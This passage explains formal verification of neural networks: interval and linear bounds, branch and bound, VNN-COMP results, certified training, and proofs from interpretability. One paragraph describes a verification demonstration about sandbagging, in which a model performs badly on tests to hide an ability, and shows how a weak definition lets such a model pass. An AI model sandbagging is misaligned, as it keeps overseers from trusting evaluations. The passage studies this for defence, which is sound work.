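which is 1 if x and y are 0 and z is 1, and 0 for every other choice. The first output of the network is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it equals 1 exactly when the values meet every condition. Fractions would spoil this, because setting every variable to ½ switches off all the neurons. A second output therefore adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. For inputs between 0 and 1, this sum is zero only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1.

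If a verifier could always decide quickly whether some input makes a network's first output 1 and its second output 0, it could also quickly solve 3-SAT and every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such verifier exists.

This puzzle network is also constructed, with small whole-number weights. Its derivation proves what it outputs for each choice of values, but not whether any choice produces the outputs in question. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ choices. Not all constructed networks are therefore easy to verify. The card-number network was easy only because its hidden neurons all compute the same total.

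### Intervals, straight lines and case splits

Suppose gradient descent trains the |x| network on inputs from −1 to 1 and stops at slightly wrong weights:

N(x) = ReLU(1.02x) + ReLU(−0.97x) + 0.01

Interval arithmetic bounds the first neuron between 0 and 1.02 and the second between 0 and 0.97, so it bounds the output between 0.01 and 2.00. The true maximum is 1.03. The upper bound is nearly twice as high because it is calculated as if both neurons could reach their maximum at the same input, although one reaches it at x = 1 and the other at x = −1.

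Linear bounds avoid this mistake by keeping x in the calculation. On this range, each ReLU lies on or below the straight line that joins its two end points:

ReLU(1.02x) ≤ 0.51x + 0.51

ReLU(−0.97x) ≤ −0.485x + 0.485

Adding these lines and the constant gives N(x) ≤ 0.025x + 1.005. This is at most 1.03, which is exactly right.

Linear bounds are still too loose to show that N is close to |x|, because the best straight lines only place N(x) − |x| between −0.99 and 1.005. Splitting the inputs at zero solves this. If x is zero or more, the second neuron is off, and the difference is 0.02x + 0.01, which lies between 0.01 and 0.03. If x is negative, the first neuron is off, and the difference is 0.03x + 0.01, which lies between −0.02 and 0.01. The trained network is therefore within 0.03 of the absolute value for every input from −1 to 1. This certificate holds only for that range, and at x =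 100 the network is wrong by 2.01.

Branch and bound combines bounds with case splits. The verifier calculates bounds, and if they don't settle the question, it splits the problem into cases, for example one where a neuron is on and one where it is off. It then calculates new bounds for each case, and repeats this process until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. With k undecided neurons there can be 2ᵏ cases.

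Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, also splits cases, but only when necessary. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the solver to image networks, explains that Reluplex builds on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear conditions. Reluplex temporarily allows mismatches between a ReLU's input and output and corrects them as it goes. Katz and colleagues used it on networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. These networks were ten times larger than earlier methods could handle, and each has 300 neurons, so trying every on-off combination would be infeasible.

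Verifiers can skip neurons that are always on or always off. For example, if a neuron's input z always lies between 4 and 6, its output is z. But 5 + ReLU(z − 5) − ReLU(5 − z) also equals z, and both of its neurons switch in the middle of the range. ReluSplitter, a software tool, makes changes of this kind to produce a network that computes the same function but is harder to verify. By contrast, special-purpose algorithms can quickly verify two-level lattice networks, which choose between weighted sums in a fixed pattern. The difficulty of verification therefore depends on how the weights express a function and on whether the verifier can use their structure.

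### What current tools can verify

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 16 main sets of problems. In July 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 main sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The problems included:

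| Networks | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | ten rules about which advice to give |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | the class stays the same throughout a box around a sentence and its rewordings |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | two safety conditions hold in every state within set limits |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | the class stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
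| Database and streaming software | 33,000 to 37 million | errors stay within limits, or larger inputs give larger outputs |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | the class stays the same when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change slightly |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds and branch and bound on a graphics card. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created with Claude Code in two months, settled 3,108. A deliberately simple tool that uses linear bounds without case splits found 544 proofs, which suggests how much splitting and careful engineering add.

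These are strong results, but the 94% can't be generalized to all trained networks, because the people who propose the problems choose ones that are difficult yet feasible. For the vision transformers, they removed most of the problems that a simple method could prove or an attack could disprove. None of the networks in the main sets is a modern language model.

Most of the properties are also much narrower than a full specification. A proof about one photo covers only small changes to that photo, so each photo needs its own. Proofs for the software and controller problems come closer to the guarantees of constructed networks because they cover whole ranges of inputs.

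Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Edoardo Manino contributed 100 logic-puzzle networks with known answers, half of them solvable, to test the tools. The organisers check counterexamples by running the network. They do not yet require a checkable proof when a tool reports that there is no counterexample, but they describe requiring one as a long-term goal.

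### Training for a provable property

Developers can make a network easier to verify through certified training, which reduces both the ordinary loss and an upper bound on the loss under any permitted change to a training example.

Training against a loose bound can make a network less accurate, as the network N shows. Suppose the requirement is that its output never exceeds 1.5 for inputs from −1 to 1. The network already meets this requirement, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2.00 and so cannot prove it. If training shrinks the two weights until their sum is 1.49, the interval proof succeeds, but the output at x = 1 or x = −1 is then at most 0.755, when it should be 1. Better bounds or a different arrangement of neurons would reduce this drop in accuracy, and developers usually mix the worst-case loss with a less demanding one.

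Konstantin Kaulen's contribution to the competition gives current figures for larger networks. These are image classifiers, with a verification attempt of up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images:

| Test and permitted change per pixel | Network | Correct | Provably correct for all permitted changes | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
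| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and networks trained without this requirement classify well over 95% of images correctly, so the provable property comes with a large loss of accuracy. The wide network in the second row has fewer proofs than the standard one above it, but many more images were left undecided because the verifier ran out of time. The wide network might therefore be the more robust of the two.

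*AI Safety via Static Analysis* (gelisam, 2026), a blog post by the software engineer Samuel Gélineau, describes a much smaller demonstration that trains a network towards a property the developer chooses. The network's inputs form a grid, and after training it is right on nearly all of them, though the few mistakes fall in different places each time it is trained. The chosen property is that no mistake falls in the top row. Gélineau's verifier uses interval arithmetic, so its computation grows only linearly with the number of weights. It never accepts a network that violates the property, though it may reject some that satisfy it.

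Training repeatedly until the verifier accepted a network did not work, so Gélineau changed backpropagation to balance the ordinary loss against the safety property. This is a toy example, but it shows that a developer can train a network for a property and then prove that the network has it.

A second demonstration concerns sandbagging, in which a model performs badly in tests to hide an ability. The model adds numbers in different contexts, some representing tests and others real use. Gélineau counts a model as honest if it makes at least one mistake in every context. If the verifier proves that the model gets a particular sum wrong in every context, the model meets this definition. The proof is valid, but the definition is weak, because a model could get half its sums wrong in tests and nearly all of them right in real use, and still pass by always getting one particular sum wrong.

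Attention is an obstacle for this method because it makes the intervals too wide to be useful. One cause is that interval arithmetic treats the shares of attention as independent, although they must add up to one. Suppose a head averages the values 8 and 4, and each share could be anything from a quarter to three quarters. The average must lie between 5 and 7, but interval arithmetic gives a range from 3 to 9. In a funding proposal, *Fine-tuning a coding model to bypass the difficulty of verifying attention layers*, Gélineau suggests having a language model translate the weights into program code that is easier to analyse. He acknowledges that the translation may be too difficult, or that the resulting code may be no easier to check.

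### Guarantees that hold for any weights

Some guarantees come from a network's design and hold whatever weights training produces. A softmax at the end produces positive numbers that add up to one (apart from rounding). A final ReLU prevents negative outputs. An engineer could likewise limit a trained cart controller's output to the range from −1 to 1, so that it never commands a move of more than one metre.

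*Constraint Unlearnability in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) argues that training cannot replace this kind of design when a condition must hold exactly. One such condition is that the outputs add up to one in a network with no final softmax. The paper's theorem covers smooth activation functions such as GELU, for which the network's output is an analytic function of both the inputs and the weights. An analytic function, such as the sum of the outputs minus one, is zero either everywhere or only on a negligible set of points. So if the outputs fail to add up to one for even one input, they fail for almost every input.

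The same argument then applies to the weights. A network with more weights than training conditions has many settings that fit all the examples. Some of these settings also fit an extra, invented example that breaks the condition, so not all of them meet it. By the all-or-nothing rule, almost none do, so gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of ending at a setting that meets the condition. The proof assumes that training fits the examples exactly and that the settings that fit them form a single connected set. The second assumption is known to be false for some datasets.

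The theorem has limited consequences for trained networks because it counts even an error of a billionth as a violation. It does not rule out approximate success, which is often enough, and it does not cover ReLU networks or limits such as "never above 1". It helps explain why certificates for trained networks usually have an error bound above zero.

Guarantees that come from a network's design also tend to be weak. For example, a medical classifier can be guaranteed to output probabilities that sum to one and still assign 99% probability to the wrong disease.

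### Proofs from reverse-engineering

If a derivation makes proof easier, researchers might be able to recover something like one from a trained network. Jason Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on transformers with a single attention layer, which they had trained to find the largest of several numbers. (He is not the Gross who verified the taxi.)

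Running a trained network on every possible input can establish exactly how accurate it is. A network that takes four numbers from 0 to 63, for instance, has about 17 million possible inputs. An explanation of how the network works can reduce the computation needed. Suppose an attention head gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A checking program can then compare numbers in pairs to find how much extra attention the larger one gets. It calculates the most harm the remaining attention could do, and counts an input as correct only if the network would still give the right answer in that worst case.

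*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A program takes the weights and an explanation of the network, and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. This also tests the explanation, because a wrong one will usually give a low guaranteed accuracy and a needlessly complicated one will give a long proof. The paper also cites later work with the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

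Jason Gross and colleagues found that more understanding led to shorter proofs, but they could not shorten the part about what the head copies by much. They identify the main obstacle as small errors that add up, because many weights in a trained network differ slightly from the tidy explanation, in no particular pattern. Suppose 100 such differences can each change a score by up to 0.01. If they are random, they will mostly cancel and change it by about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a change of 1. In a network compiled by Tracr, the weights that should be zero are exactly zero, so they add no error. This is probably the clearest advantage of constructed networks for verification, apart from their specifications. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases instead, but these would no longer be certificates in the sense used here.

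Scaling the method up would require explanations of much larger networks, and two leading research teams have moved away from seeking complete ones. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical value. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's main goal had been to understand a network's mechanisms fully. The team now gives priority to safety work that could help immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity and finding the causes of bad behaviour. Such work can be very useful without proving anything about all inputs. There is little prospect of compact proofs for large language models without complete explanations, though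 these decisions don't show that such explanations are impossible.

### What training misses when a rule exists

When people know the exact rule, they can compare constructed and trained networks directly. Shaw and colleagues did this for the task of deciding whether a row of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. They trained transformers on rows of up to 20 bits and tested them on rows of 21 to 40. The constructed networks were always right. The trained networks were right on some of the longer rows, but not on those with more ones than any training example.

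The researchers explain this with a second program for the same task, which counts the ones and looks up in a table whether the count is odd. Rows of 20 bits never use the entry for 23 ones, so the training examples give no reason to learn it. The program that passes the parity from neighbour to neighbour uses the same few rules at every position, and short rows use all of them.

To test this explanation, Shaw and colleagues removed every part of each program that was not needed for the training examples. They also trained the feed-forward layers to copy each program's intermediate steps, not just its final answers. The trained networks succeeded and failed on the same kinds of rows as the reduced programs. When the neighbour-to-neighbour program referred to "the position to the left" instead of numbered positions, the networks trained on its steps worked at every length tested. Networks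 trained by gradient descent can therefore learn the general method, at least when they are given the program's steps to copy.

Training on answers alone was not enough on SCAN either, the benchmark of commands such as "jump twice". The compiled network got every example right, while trained transformers did poorly on the difficult tests, even with 256 layers to process the command and 256 to generate the actions.

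Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a broader comparison. For each task, they trained networks with the same design as the written one, and also versions four times as wide for most tasks. They tried several training settings, chose the best on separate data and trained it three times. The written networks got 100% on all of these tests:

| Training data | Test | Trained networks correct |
|---|---|---|
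| 10.24 million card numbers | new card numbers | 49–51% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Roman numerals from 1 to 999 | 1,000 to 3,999 | 0% |
| dates from 1900 to 2099 | dates in other centuries | 7–15% (guessing gives 14%) |
| 1% of 8-bit arithmetic problems | the remaining additions | 42–54% |
| 20,000 chess positions | new positions | 89% |
| 3,000 internet addresses | new addresses | 98% |
| a stream of new Sudoku grids | further grids | 100% |

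Two theorems help explain the failures on dates and card numbers, and the first concerns missing data. The gradient for a first-layer weight is a multiple of that weight's input, so if an input is zero in every training example, the data never changes its weights. In the calendar network, separate inputs represent the digits of the century, and some of these are always zero for dates from 1900 to 2099. Entering the century as a single number did not help, and accuracy fell to 3% or less. The theorem's second part shows that no choice of inputs can solve the problem in general. Suppose two tax schedules are identical up to an income of $600,000, but above that one has a rate 5 percentage points higher. The tax on $1.6 million then differs by $50,000. A learner that sees only incomes up to $600,000 cannot tell the schedules apart, so its answer for $1.6 million will be wrong by at least $25,000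 for at least one of them.

The other theorem concerns checksums like the card-number rule. If the digits are random, knowing any 15 of the 16 reveals nothing about whether the number is valid, because exactly one of the ten possible values for the remaining digit makes it valid. A network that has learned part of the pattern therefore has no advantage over one that has learned none. The theorem also covers similar rules that double a different selection of digits. If two such rules differ in eight positions, the correlation between their answers is only about 1 in 700,000. The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever rule produced the training answers, and the difference shrinks exponentially as the numbers get longer.

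This theorem is about a family of rules, whereas the experiment used a single rule and equal numbers of valid and invalid examples, so the result in the table is consistent with the theorem but does not follow from it. In a further experiment with random digits, which is closer to the theorem's setting, accuracy was also no better than guessing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have no theorem for the Roman numerals. The letter M does occur in the training data, in numerals such as CM for 900, but never at the start.

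The researchers first claimed that gradient descent could not find the Sudoku rule, but withdrew the claim when longer training succeeded. After 8,000 steps, the chosen setting was right on only 60% of validation grids. After 30,000 steps, all three runs were right on every one of 12,000 test grids, and networks no larger than the one with analytically derived weights did equally well. The failures on chess and addresses may also be partly due to too little data, since earlier networks learned the address rule perfectly when trained on ten to a hundred times as many examples.

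The comparison is uneven, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge, because the person writing the weights knows the rule, while the trained network is given only data. Someone who knows the calendar rule can generate correct examples from every century and has no reason to stop at 2099. The 8-bit arithmetic unit has so few inputs that a developer could train a network on all of them and then test it on all of them. Passing would prove the network correct for the machine and order of addition used in the test. These experiments measure what the examples leave out, and they are weak evidence about what training could do with full access to the rule.

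The Sudoku networks offer a fairer comparison, because one with analytically derived weights and one trained by gradient descent share the same design, size and specification, and both get every test grid right. Only the network with derived weights has a certificate that covers every filled grid. The check behind that certificate depends on an exact pattern of weights that nothing in gradient descent favors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not report trying to verify the trained network another way. A general verifier might succeed, or it might find a grid that the network gets wrong and the 12,000 tests missed.
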